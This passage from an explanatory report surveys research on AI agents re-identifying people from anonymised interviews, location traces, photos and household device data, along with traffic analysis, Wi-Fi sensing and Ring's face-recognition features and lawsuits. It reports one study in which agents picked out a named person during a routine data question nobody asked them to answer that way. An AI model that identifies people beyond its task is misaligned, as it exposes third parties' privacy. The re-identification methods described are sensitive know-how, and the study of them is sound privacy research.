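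The forums may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the identifications could have come from memory. Lermen and colleagues point out that the model identified a larger share of people when allowed to reason for longer, which memory alone wouldn't explain. Wen and Li tested memory directly by turning off web search and giving models newly written interviews about real people. Three models still named 15% to 28% of the subjects. Because the interviews were new, the models must have relied on training data about the people themselves, most of whom had public careers. Such data wouldn't help a model name Joan, the Hallorans' physical therapist.

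Lermen's estimate for cases where few people have a match deserves more doubt than the other results. In most of the tests, the right person was certain to be in the pool, which real investigators can't count on. The researchers calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their Reddit method would still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That would require the system to wrongly name a match for only about one in a million of the people who had none. The test included 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that small.

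### Identifying real interviewees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed identifying details from 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, then published them. Several teams have since tried to identify the interviewees, and their attempts are the closest thing to a real attack on anonymised text.

Tianshi Li first matched 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects, by finding the papers the scientists had described. Lermen and colleagues later judged that they had identified 9 of 33 scientists, or 27%. Lermen's own summary gives the same nine as a share of all 125 scientists in the collection, or 7%. For both figures, the researchers judged each match by hand, and no answer key exists. Ko and colleagues also found six scientists, but neither team disclosed names, so they can't tell whether these are the same six Li found.

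Wen and Li ran an agent on the whole collection, which is mostly interviews with people in other kinds of work. The agent returned confident answers for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these it had found the published dataset itself, and in three it had found a business. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each remaining name and kept only those that came up in at least three runs. That left 43 people, 3.4% of the total. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake three times, so even these 43 aren't certain.

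To get answers they could be certain of, Wen and Li built a substitute for Anthropic's interviews. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to, and had a language model write an interview for each in the same style. Thirty human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones. The researchers then tested 15 combinations of models and settings on the invented interviews, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the subjects.

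Each model could suggest several names per interview, and most of the suggestions were wrong. For the six strongest combinations that could search the web, only 18% to 45% of the names were correct. But the models also rated their confidence in each name, and 89% to 97% of the names rated "high" or "very high" were correct. An attacker could use these ratings to discard most of the wrong names without knowing the right ones. The same cut-off doesn't work for every model, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high" and 97% of the time when it rated it "very high".

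Occupation also mattered. Averaged over all the combinations, the confident answers included the right name for 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, and about half of the confident answers about actors were wrong. Professors have staff pages and publication lists that match hardly anyone else, but many actors share the same film credit.

Removing names from the text did little to protect people. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model could still identify 85% of the subjects. The software masks proper names, but models could often identify someone from an ordinary phrase about their role, project and number of years in the job.

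All 822 of these people had advertised themselves online, and over 40% were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Wen and Li say the results are not an estimate for the general population. The 3.4% from the real interviews is probably closer to the true rate for ordinary professionals, although it could be too low, since the agent may have missed people whom a stronger one would find.

### Location traces

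Thees and colleagues returned to Krumm's problem of getting from a location trace to a name. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who gave their real home and work addresses, and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each pair of addresses. They added invented leisure stops to make identification harder, and modelled the sampling rate and errors on data that a broker had sold.

The system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first found where the phone was at night and during the working day. It converted those places into addresses and checked a national register to see how many homes each building contained. Then it searched directories, employers' websites and social media for someone who matched both addresses. It was supposed to stop if the evidence was too weak at any point, for example because the home was in a large block of flats.

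The agent named 19 people and was right about 18 of them, or 42% of the 43 participants, compared with Krumm's 5%. It averaged $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The researchers had also searched the web by hand and found 25 participants who could be named, and the agent identified 18 of them. Because it gave only 19 answers, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99%.

Switzerland may be a favourable place for such a test. It has a detailed public register of buildings, and 19 of the participants appeared in a public residential directory. About half lived in single-household buildings. Identifying people from real traces might be easier, because the traces would include actual visits to a gym or a church, but it might also be harder, because real GPS data can be noisier.

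For the Hallorans, the trace from Greg's phone would show a home and an office, a combination that probably fits only him. Irene seldom goes out. Her phone would lead to the house, but because four people live there, the agent might find only the surname. Thees and colleagues counted such cases as partial successes, and the surname might be enough for someone looking for a particular elderly woman.

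Companies sometimes try to disguise location traces by hiding the real locations and dates. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) recovered both for a published set of 100,000 trajectories in Japan, using where people gather and when they are active. A few observations were then often enough to single someone out. However, they measured only whether trajectories were unique and did not link them to names.

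### Photographs

The tests on photographs concern places more than people. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives results from a test called DoxBench, in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, guessed where people had taken ordinary photos. Half its first guesses were within 5.5 kilometres. On a separate set of photos of people at private homes, when o3 could use web search and zoom, half were within 1.1 kilometres, which is close enough to identify the neighbourhood but not the house.

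Later models may be much better, and the usual tests have made them look worse than they are. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines five standard photo collections. In four of them, most test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so specialised programs could score well by recognising the photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When no photographer appeared in both the test and reference data, one leading program placed 47% of street photos in the right country, down from 73%. Two general-purpose models that use no reference photos, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved into first and second place. Someone trying to locate a photo may now do better with an ordinary commercial model than with specialist software.

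Ring doesn't need AI to identify the Hallorans from their video, since it already has their address. AI identification would matter if a clip leaked without the address.

### What an agent can find once it has a name

In December 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR released *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. They had an agent compile files on about 140 volunteers, according to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). The volunteers' identities were already known, so the study tested how much an agent can find out about someone rather than whether it can identify the person behind an anonymous record.

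The agent matched the results of professional private investigators for $16, while the investigators cost nearly $300, or roughly 18 times as much. The last section's higher estimate assumed three hours of human work per profile, while this figure comes from an actual comparison.

A full file cost about $100 and averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos. Of the 89 volunteers who read theirs to the end, 80% found at least one thing that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. One file exposed an affair by lining up the dates of a volunteer's past and present relationships. The volunteers rated the files' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, but this is a general rating rather than a count of errors, so a file could score 8 and still contain a damaging mistake.

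### Would it work on household records?

Most of these experiments used public writing, and the location test used simulated phones. None involved identifying a person from doorbell video, a smart-speaker recording or a device log. Ko and colleagues' two tests on private text come closest to household records.

The first test used search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with the users' names removed. Ko's team left out people who had searched for themselves and picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the team had chosen promising histories, ten out of 40 is not a general success rate, but the result shows that an agent can identify people from private records that don't contain their names. Identifying these ten people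 also linked their names to years-old searches, which could include searches about illness, debt or a family crisis.

The second test used ChatGPT conversations, which resemble what someone might say to Alexa+. From 1,916 sessions, the researchers selected 30 that touched on private matters and masked the names. The agent identified one person, correctly, from a group of at most 12 users. Most of the conversations only narrowed the search to a broad type of person.

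The four stages of Lermen's method would work better on some of the Hallorans' records than on others. Extraction should work on any text, including Greg's email and the transcripts of Denise's requests to Alexa. A video must first be described in text, and "woman in a blue tunic with a shoulder bag" contains far less information than hundreds of forum comments. If the film test's results carry over to video, a single clip would rarely be enough to identify someone, and Joan, who comes every week, would be easier to identify than a courier who came once. None of these studies tested this on video.

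For an event inside the house, the search stage has only four candidates, far fewer than in any of Lermen's tests, but choosing between them still isn't easy. When somebody turns up the thermostat, the log contains a temperature and a time. Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, explain that household sensors generally don't record who set them off, and that researchers in one earlier health study had to discard data from two-person homes because they couldn't tell the residents apart. Chen, Cumin and colleagues trained two models, one of them a language model, on sensor events already labelled with the right resident. Both beat older methods on three public datasets, but they say the language model still needs testing in real homes. An outsider who got hold of the Hallorans' logs would have no such labels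 to train on.

A visitor could be anyone, so the agent has to find some trace of the right person. Wen and Li found that most attempts failed at this step. Once the subject's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified the subject correctly 91% of the time, but even the best combination brought up the name for only 53% of subjects. Joan's clinic may list its staff online, but Walt, the neighbour with the dog, may have no public page that mentions anything a doorbell camera could capture.

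The reasoning stage probably carries over best to smart-home data, since comparing two untidy descriptions is much the same task whatever they describe. Agents may even identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of invented tables, one with names removed, in which exactly one person appeared in both, and asked a routine business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 77% of these cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Each table had only ten rows, so the rates would be different in a real company's database. But an analyst at a doorbell company who asked an agent about delivery patterns might get a courier's name along with the answer.

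Calibration has the least support of any stage. The confidence scores in these studies were useful because the researchers could check them against known answers for forum posts or interviews. An agent that is right 95% of the time when it reports high confidence about a professor could be right half the time when it reports the same confidence about a woman on a porch. To find out, a police force or camera company would need a large set of visits for which it already knew the visitor's identity.

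## What do home devices reveal without their content?

The methods in the last section all required something to read or look at, such as a forum post, a photo or a list of places. Encryption can hide a home's content from outsiders, but anyone watching the traffic can still see when the devices send data and how much. When Joan rings the Hallorans' doorbell at 10:30, for example, an observer can't see her in the encrypted video but can see that the camera uploaded a burst of data at that time.

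What an observer can learn depends on where they are.

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Size and timing of the traffic leaving the home, and which servers it goes to | Which device sent it, because the router merges the traffic |
| Someone within radio range | Size and timing of each device's traffic, and the device's hardware address | Which servers it goes to |
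| App on a phone that uses the home Wi-Fi | Names and services that other devices announce | Most of the other devices' traffic |
| Cloud company behind the assistant | Commands and device states in readable form | Anything the home doesn't send it |

### The size and timing of traffic

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the size and timing of messages without reading them. It works well on home devices because most of them do only a few things. A motion sensor has two states, so a burst of traffic from one at 3 a.m. probably means somebody is up. *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) describes an early laboratory test on four devices: a sleep monitor, a Nest camera, an Amazon Echo and a Belkin switch. From the switch's traffic alone, an observer could tell when someone turned an appliance on or off.

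In *Peek-a-Boo*, Acar, Fereidooni and colleagues (2018) went further and tried to work out what people were doing. They assumed an observer within radio range, such as a neighbour or someone who had hidden a receiver nearby. They recorded traffic from 22 devices in a laboratory and trained software to identify each device, detect when it was active, determine its state (such as on or off) and infer human activities from the states of several devices. For the last step, 15 people acted out daily routines in a mock smart home. The software recognised six activities, including walking between rooms and entering or leaving the house, with 93% to 100% accuracy.

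Those percentages apply only if the earlier steps succeeded. Acar and colleagues point out that a real observer has to get every step right. Multiplying their scores of roughly 93%, 91% and 94% for the first three steps and 95% for recognising a walk between rooms gives about 76% for the whole chain. Only one person used the mock home at a time, and the final test had only two recordings of each activity. The observer also needed to train on devices of the same brand and type.

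An internet provider can monitor a home's devices without a receiver nearby, but it sees less detail than someone who has one. Small Zigbee and Bluetooth devices reach the internet through a hub, so the provider may see one stream for several of them. Even so, *Spying on the Smart Home* (Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) showed that a provider could infer private activities from the encrypted traffic of commercial devices.

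### Names and addresses that devices broadcast

Wi-Fi devices attach a hardware address to their messages, and the first part of that address often identifies the manufacturer. Many Bluetooth devices also broadcast a name, which can include the exact model. A neighbour can collect both without joining the home network.

Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, tested what someone with ordinary computing skills could do with this information. With the resident's consent, they spent three weeks monitoring a real five-room flat with 10 to 12 wireless devices. They put three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) in the living room and treated the rest of the flat as the neighbour's home. They used free network software and simple scripts, with no machine learning.

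The researchers used the addresses, names and traffic to list the devices and work out when the resident was at home, working, watching television or asleep. They also detected two overnight guests when unfamiliar phones joined the Wi-Fi at about 21:00 and 22:00. One guest's phone became active at 04:00, suggesting its owner had woken up, and both phones left at about 11:45. The researchers give no overall accuracy rate, and data from a single flat wouldn't be enough to calculate a meaningful one.

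The phones revealed more than the smart-home devices did. Simple traffic counts couldn't show whether a smart bulb was on, and signal strength pointed in the right direction for only four of six fixed devices. But the devices helped the researchers guess what each room was for, which made the phones' movements easier to interpret.

Even if a visitor like Joan never joins the Hallorans' Wi-Fi, her phone may still send probe requests, short messages used to find known networks. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), a longer thesis on the same experiment, used these requests to fill gaps in the residents' weekly schedules. Many phones now change their hardware address at random, which makes it harder to recognise the same phone later.

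Installing a new device exposed the most. Several devices briefly opened an unencrypted network of their own, and their phone apps sent the home's Wi-Fi password across it in plain text. A neighbour listening at the time could have joined the home network. The resident's phone also exposed the names of services such as Google and Spotify, which devices announce so that other devices can find them. An app on a phone that has joined the Wi-Fi may be able to collect such announcements without radio equipment, but Roszeitis and colleagues didn't test such an app.

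### Recognising people from Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi sensing can detect people who carry no device. A body in the path of a radio signal absorbs and reflects some of it, and people disturb the signal differently because they walk differently. Since about 2013, many routers have used beamforming, which steers the signal towards each phone or laptop. To make this work, the devices regularly send unencrypted reports of how the signal is reaching them.

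*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) recorded the signal reports that Wi-Fi devices send to their router while 197 people walked through a test area, and got usable data from 161 of them. A model trained on some of each person's walks and tested on the rest identified the right person 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Someone within range can collect these reports with ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, without the network password.

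That result depends heavily on the set-up. The model chose among people it had been trained on, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a stranger. When the researchers trained it on reports from a device in one position and tested it on reports from a device elsewhere, accuracy mostly fell below 5%. The participants, who were 23 on average, wore no baggy clothes, skirts or heels, and each did all their walks in a single visit of up to an hour. Todt and colleagues leave open how well the method would work over time or with other objects moving around.

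The model also recognises only a way of walking, so an observer has to learn whose walk it is in some other way, for example by noting which phone the person usually carries. Wi-Fi sensing might show which of the Hallorans turned up the thermostat, but only to an observer who already had labelled recordings of the family in that house.

### Commands and device logs

The company behind a cloud assistant receives the user's commands, so it doesn't need to guess from bursts of traffic. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks at 9 p.m. for a cool living room and the television, then at 10 p.m. for locked doors and a comfortable bedroom. From these commands, the company could infer that the person watched television for an hour and then went to bed.

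This example is an illustration, but the researchers also ran a test in which GPT-4 played a curious cloud company. A small language model in the home hid each real command among 2, 4, 9 or 19 invented ones, and GPT-4 tried to pick out the real one. The company would know every command if there were no decoys, but GPT-4 succeeded far less often with them, and its success rate fell further as the number of decoys rose. Seeing more rounds of commands didn't help. The test didn't measure whether GPT-4 could reconstruct an evening correctly, and a current model might be better at spotting the fakes.

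Device logs are harder to interpret than spoken commands. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could spot problems in these logs, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together or a tap left on. The logs were either snapshots of 62 devices or sequences of up to 4,732 device events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 66.1% of the time on snapshots and 57.8% on sequences.

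We can learn little about surveillance from these scores. The models are no longer current, GPT-5 generated part of the data, and noticing a faulty humidifier may be harder than noticing that everyone has gone to bed. The task is realistic, since other researchers have built a language-model system, ADL-LLM, to recognise daily activities from home sensors. But neither the decoy test nor SmartBench measures how accurately an agent could reconstruct the Hallorans' Tuesday from real logs.

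### Clues in an assistant's replies

An assistant that writes messages for its owner can reveal private facts to the recipient without stating them. If it books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the person handling the booking can probably guess the condition.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 950 invented cases to measure how often an assistant's replies reveal sensitive facts about a user. In each case, the assistant received the user's background, a few records pointing to one sensitive attribute (such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble) and a routine request about travel, meals or scheduling. A separate language model saw only the request and the reply, and made three guesses at the attribute. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the assistant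 had no sensitive records.

| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Guessed, ordinary instructions | Stated, privacy instructions | Guessed, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

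Telling the assistant to protect privacy nearly stopped three of the models from stating the attribute, but it was much less effective against guessing. With the instruction, the share of tasks completed correctly fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. The leak rates are higher than a single reply would produce, because the researchers generated five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them gave the attribute away. The cases contained no smart-home logs, but an assistant that can read Greg's email and arrange the family's appointments would be in a similar position.

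### From the laboratory to an ordinary home

Most of this evidence comes from places simpler than a family home. Jüttner and Buchmann (2026), in *Simulating the Resident*, explain that recordings from real homes are expensive, cover few households and don't generalise well to other families or devices. They instead have a language model invent residents and daily schedules, which laboratory equipment can then act out. They admit they haven't shown whether invented residents are as irregular and forgetful as real ones.

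Detailed inferences are the most likely to fail outside the laboratory. An observer needs training data from similar devices to recognise activities, and recordings from the same position to recognise people by their walk. Several people moving around at once would make both harder. Simple facts are easier to infer, and an observer with months of data can wait for a pattern to repeat. The one test in a real flat detected absence, sleep and overnight guests with basic tools. The walls between separate flats might weaken the signals more than the interior wall in that test did, but those three inferences seem plausible in many homes.

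None of the traffic or Wi-Fi studies used an AI agent. An agent could make such attacks easier by writing the scripts and looking up the hardware addresses, though somebody would still have to place a receiver or have access to the provider's data. An agent could also use the timing of traffic as a clue for record linkage. For example, a burst of traffic every Tuesday at 10:30 would fit the clinic's email, though it wouldn't reveal on its own that Irene is having treatment.

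### Defences and what they cost

Most research has focused on attacks rather than defenses. Baena, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting*, found 531 papers on identifying devices or activities from network traffic and only 38 on preventing it. Some of the 531 have a protective purpose, such as detecting a hacked camera.

The main defence is traffic shaping, which pads real messages, delays them or adds fake ones so that bursts of traffic no longer match events. In 2017, Apthorpe and colleagues found that an extra 40 kilobytes per second was enough to protect users' activities. At that rate, constant shaping would add about 104 gigabytes a month, which many home connections could handle but which would be too much for some data caps.

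Later work is less optimistic. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *I Still See You*, compared 13 defences against an observer such as an internet provider. Five of them show the range:

| Defence | Chance that it fails to hide an activity | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fake traffic | 87% | 97% |
| RepEL | 33% | 100% |
| PAROS | 15% | 42% |
| PrivacyGuard | 14% | 67% |
| Tamarow | 3.4% | 199% |

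All of these defences except PAROS need an extra device or computer in the home. Small differences between them may mean little, because earlier studies used different data and measures of success. Wang and colleagues then built a new attack that turns the disguised traffic into pictures and looks for patterns the disguise doesn't hide. Using 20 days of traffic from 22 devices, they concluded that even the strongest existing defences were insufficient.

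There is no ready defence against Wi-Fi sensing. Todt and colleagues found that sending fewer beamforming reports hardly reduced its accuracy. Encrypting the reports would stop anyone without the network password from reading them, but it would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and might make some devices incompatible.

Traffic shaping also hides nothing from the cloud company, which still receives the real commands. The alternative is to run the assistant at home. HomeLLaMA, a home assistant built by Huang, Shen and colleagues, needs a computer with up to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. It responds slightly more slowly than cloud assistants, which took about five seconds on average, and is worse than GPT-4 at choosing which devices a request calls for. It asks permission before sending a difficult request to the cloud, and the ten people who tried it at length had almost stopped needing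 the cloud after 50 requests. But it protects only what people ask the assistant, so the Hallorans' doorbell would still upload its video to Ring.

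## What have the device makers already combined?

Ring sells several features that run software on video after a doorbell like the Hallorans' uploads it. Amazon and Google have also connected their assistants to cameras, calendars and email. Most of these features work within one household's account. Search Party, which Ring built to find lost dogs, searches many households' cameras at once and has caused the most alarm.

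### Questions about one household

Ring introduced Video Search in late 2024. An owner types a few words, such as "red bicycle in the driveway", and gets the matching clips. The software compares the meaning of the words with what the pictures show, so nobody has to label the clips first. In 2025 Ring added written descriptions to its phone alerts, covering what the person or animal at the door is doing. At launch, Ring offered both features only with its most expensive plan.

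A search runs only when the owner types one, but descriptions arrive automatically with the alerts. Joan, the physical therapist, can't opt out of either, though an owner can prevent both by choosing end-to-end encryption. The descriptions also turn video into text, which is the first step in matching a visit with an email.

Amazon presented its Alexa+ assistant in February 2025 and showed it checking a household's Ring video to determine whether anyone had walked the dog. Alexa+ can also pick dates out of emails and documents that a customer shares and add them to a calendar. The customer has to link the Ring account and the inbox to Alexa first.

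Google's customers have less linking to do, because one Google Account can cover the cameras, Gmail and Calendar. Google announced Gemini for Home in August 2025 and began early access that October. On the more expensive of Google's two camera plans, Gemini describes Nest clips, summarises the day's events and answers questions about past video. It can also set up a routine from a description in plain language, such as turning on the porch light when someone arrives after dark. The account holder controls all of this, and visitors have no setting of their own in either company's system.

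### How Search Party looks for a dog

Suppose Walt, the Hallorans' neighbour, loses his dog. He doesn't need a Ring camera to look for it, because Ring has opened Search Party to anyone in the United States who has its app, according to Android Authority's *The Ring app is now a must-have for all dog owners*. He posts a report in the app and starts a search, and Ring's software looks for the dog in recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. If it finds a likely match on Denise's doorbell, she gets an alert with Walt's picture of the dog and her own clip, and she can share the clip or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless Walt confirms he is still looking, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*.

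The software checks motion-triggered clips that Ring has stored in the cloud. It doesn't use live video, according to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*. Denise's camera takes part because she pays for storage. Ring excludes indoor cameras.

Ring launched Search Party in autumn 2025 and turned it on for owners automatically. It emailed them beforehand to say they could always turn it off. T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs* describes users inferring from this wording that it would be on unless they acted. Owners can switch it off for each camera in the app. The search is therefore opt-out, while the sharing is opt-in. This difference explains much of the later argument, in which Ring defends the feature by pointing to the sharing and critics mostly object to the search.

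Ring has added a feature called Fire Watch to Search Party. When Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks wildfires, reports a fire nearby, subscribers' outdoor cameras start looking for smoke and flames. Consumer Reports found that Fire Watch is also on by default. Owners can choose to send Watch Duty regular still pictures, with the camera's location and the time of each picture, and Watch Duty may put the pictures on a public map. Owners have to agree again for each fire, and the sharing stops after 24 hours unless they extend it.

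### The Super Bowl advertisement

In February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl with a 30-second film that showed cameras throughout a neighbourhood tracking a lost dog. Many viewers found it sinister. They asked on social media whether Ring would use the same system to track people, and some said they would turn the feature off, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026).

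Some owners returned their cameras, and one in Seattle filmed herself taking hers down. But Kenney (2026), in *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?*, found no evidence that customers had left in large numbers by June. Videos of people removing cameras spread widely because they are dramatic, and they are weak evidence of how many of Ring's customers left.

Within days of the advertisement, Ring and Flock Safety, a police technology company, cancelled a planned partnership that was unrelated to Search Party. Ring said the work would take too much time and money. Search Party kept its most disputed setting, and in June Kenney still described cameras with cloud storage as automatically enrolled. Ring may since have expanded the feature to the United Kingdom, but only one version of its Search Party help article lists that country, while another lists only the United States.

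Ring defends Search Party by pointing to the dogs it finds and the owner's control over sharing. Android Authority reported that the feature had reunited more than one dog a day with its owner since launch. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* put the success rate at around 0.005%. At one dog a day, that rate implies more than 7 million lost dogs a year, so Engadget seems to have counted nearly every dog lost in the country, including those whose owners never used Search Party. A fairer measure would divide the number of dogs found by the number of searches started, and allow for dogs that would have come home anyway.

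### Familiar Faces

Search Party looks for one animal across many people's cameras, while Familiar Faces, which Ring launched in the United States in December 2025, recognizes people on a single owner's cameras. It turns each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers describing the face's shape, and compares it with those in the owner's library. If Denise turned it on and labelled Joan, her phone would show "Joan at Front Door" when Joan visited the following Tuesday. A library holds up to 50 named people.

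Familiar Faces is off by default, unlike Search Party. Only the owner can turn it on, and the owner can delete any profile. Ring's app reminds owners that the law may require them to get visitors' consent first. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) argues that getting this consent is impossible in practice, since Denise could ask Joan but could hardly ask a new courier before their first visit.

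Couriers are in the worst position. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in 20 had the feature turned on, a driver would pass seven or eight such cameras a day without being able to tell which they were. After Amazon answered questions from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, his office concluded that a driver who wanted the data removed might have to ask at each of hundreds or thousands of homes.

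Ring has given two accounts of how long it keeps the faceprints of people nobody has named. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, Ring tied the period to the owner's video storage period in 2025, but its later support pages give a flat 30 days without a recognition for unnamed people and 180 days for everyone.

Google's version, Familiar Face Detection, needs a Google Home Premium subscription, and the owner has to turn it on. In October 2026, Apple announced cameras and a doorbell that recognise familiar faces, so a visitor who avoids Ring's cameras may soon encounter face recognition on another company's devices.

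### Could Ring search for a person?

Ring now has one feature that recognises faces and another that searches a whole neighbourhood. After the Super Bowl, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said, "It doesn't take much to imagine Ring eventually combining these two features." In Fortune's report this is a prediction, and EFF offered no evidence that Ring had begun to combine them.

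In February 2026 the news site 404 Media published an email that Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, had sent to staff in October 2025. Siminoff described finding dogs as the first use of Search Party and wrote that Ring could one day almost eliminate crime in neighbourhoods. It is hard to imagine using the technology against crime without searching for people or their cars. However, Siminoff didn't describe a product, give a date or mention face recognition across accounts in the email.

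In 2025, EFF asked Ring whether it would be technically able to list every camera that had detected a particular face if law enforcement compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with law enforcement. Ring answered both questions with a single "No." Read plainly, that denies both the ability and the discussions. But Ring also told EFF that it processes faces in its cloud, and it protects them there with what it calls database isolation. Keeping the databases separate would prevent a search across accounts for as long as Ring does so. An outsider can't tell how much engineering it would take to undo the separation.

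Searching for people would also produce more serious mistakes than searching for dogs. Suppose the cameras around Columbus record 100,000 different faces in a day, and a program looking for one man wrongly matches one face in 100,000, the error rate used earlier for Joan. It would flag about one innocent person a day, even if the man had left the state. When Search Party picks the wrong dog, a neighbour glances at a clip and ignores it, but a wrong match for a suspect could send police to somebody's house. Ring warns users of Familiar Faces that it can misidentify people.

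### The lawsuits over visitors' faces

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. He had visited friends and relatives whose Ring cameras used Familiar Faces, and he says Ring took his faceprint without telling him. In his complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), he asks to represent everyone in the United States whose facial data the feature collected, with a separate group for Virginians, and seeks at least $5 million.

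The best-known American law on the subject is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting a faceprint or voiceprint and lets people sue if they don't. Sigwalt can't use it because Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Illinois. Ring also doesn't offer the feature in Texas, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon, so the people best placed to sue over it have no grounds to do so. Sigwalt argues in the complaint that these exclusions prove Ring could follow stricter rules everywhere and chooses not to.

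Sigwalt relies on more general law instead. Biometric Update lists claims under Virginia's statutes on consumer protection, computer crime and the commercial use of a person's likeness, as well as negligence and unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. He also alleges intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law claim against prying into private matters in a highly offensive way. This last claim is difficult because a person's face on a doorstep is visible to anyone looking. To win on it, he would need to persuade the court that measuring and storing a face is different from seeing it.

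The complaint's allegation that Ring's 180-day limit "appears to be untrue" looks weak. The complaint bases it on the claim that an owner who cancels a subscription can come back later and find the saved profiles still working. That would contradict the limit only if the owner had stayed away for more than 180 days, and the complaint doesn't specify how long.

The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon*, and the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint, according to Hagens Berman, one of their law firms. In September Amazon and Ring asked the judge, Kymberly Evanson, to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that general state laws can't create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). In early November, SmarterArticles wrote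 that no court had yet tested the allegations or certified a class.

Amazon's first argument uses the plaintiffs' main complaint against them: visitors can't tell when a camera is scanning them. A visitor who can't tell will struggle to prove it, because the evidence is in Ring's cloud and the owner's app. Sigwalt may be better placed than most, since his friends and relatives could look for his face in their own libraries, while a courier could hardly ask every customer to do that.

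Three groups of plaintiffs sued Google in California over Nest cameras during June and July, and a judge combined the cases in September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs in one case also accuse Google of scanning children without their parents' consent (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*). In another case, eight Virginians admit that they can't say for certain which cameras scanned them, and blame Google for designing the system that way. Google's response was due on 1 December.

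A lawsuit over Alexa shows how much difference a specific law can make. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) describes a case under the Illinois act about Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise people by their voices. A federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created a voiceprint on or after 27 June 2014, so they can sue as a group. In October 2026, the two sides had not settled and had a mediation session scheduled for the 29th. Amazon's records should show who has a voiceprint, so the members of this group should be much easier to identify than everyone who has walked past a doorbell camera.

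### A camera that flies indoors

On 10 November 2026 Ring announced the Drone Cam, a small indoor drone that costs $249.99 and ships on 27 January 2027. According to McNeal's *Ring is launching a flying security camera to patrol your home* (2026), it rests in a dock and can fly to where an alarm or sensor has gone off, recording in daylight or darkness. Amazon had shown a similar device in 2020 but never put it on general sale. Ring announced a wheeled robot, the Rover Cam, alongside the drone, and Ubergizmo's *Ring Launches an Indoor Flying Camera and a Wheeled Security Robot* (2026) reports that both are for homes and businesses.

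Ring's drone combines records that customers have so far kept in separate devices. When a door sensor detects an opening, the drone goes to film what opened. It also needs a map of the rooms to find its way. In an interview summarized in TWiT's *Is Amazon’s Ring Drone Cam a Privacy Risk?* (2026), Matthew Guariglia of EFF said Amazon had explained little about how it stores these maps or whether it deletes them when a customer closes an account. Amazon can also access the footage for up to 24 hours under Ring's new encryption scheme, according to the summary.

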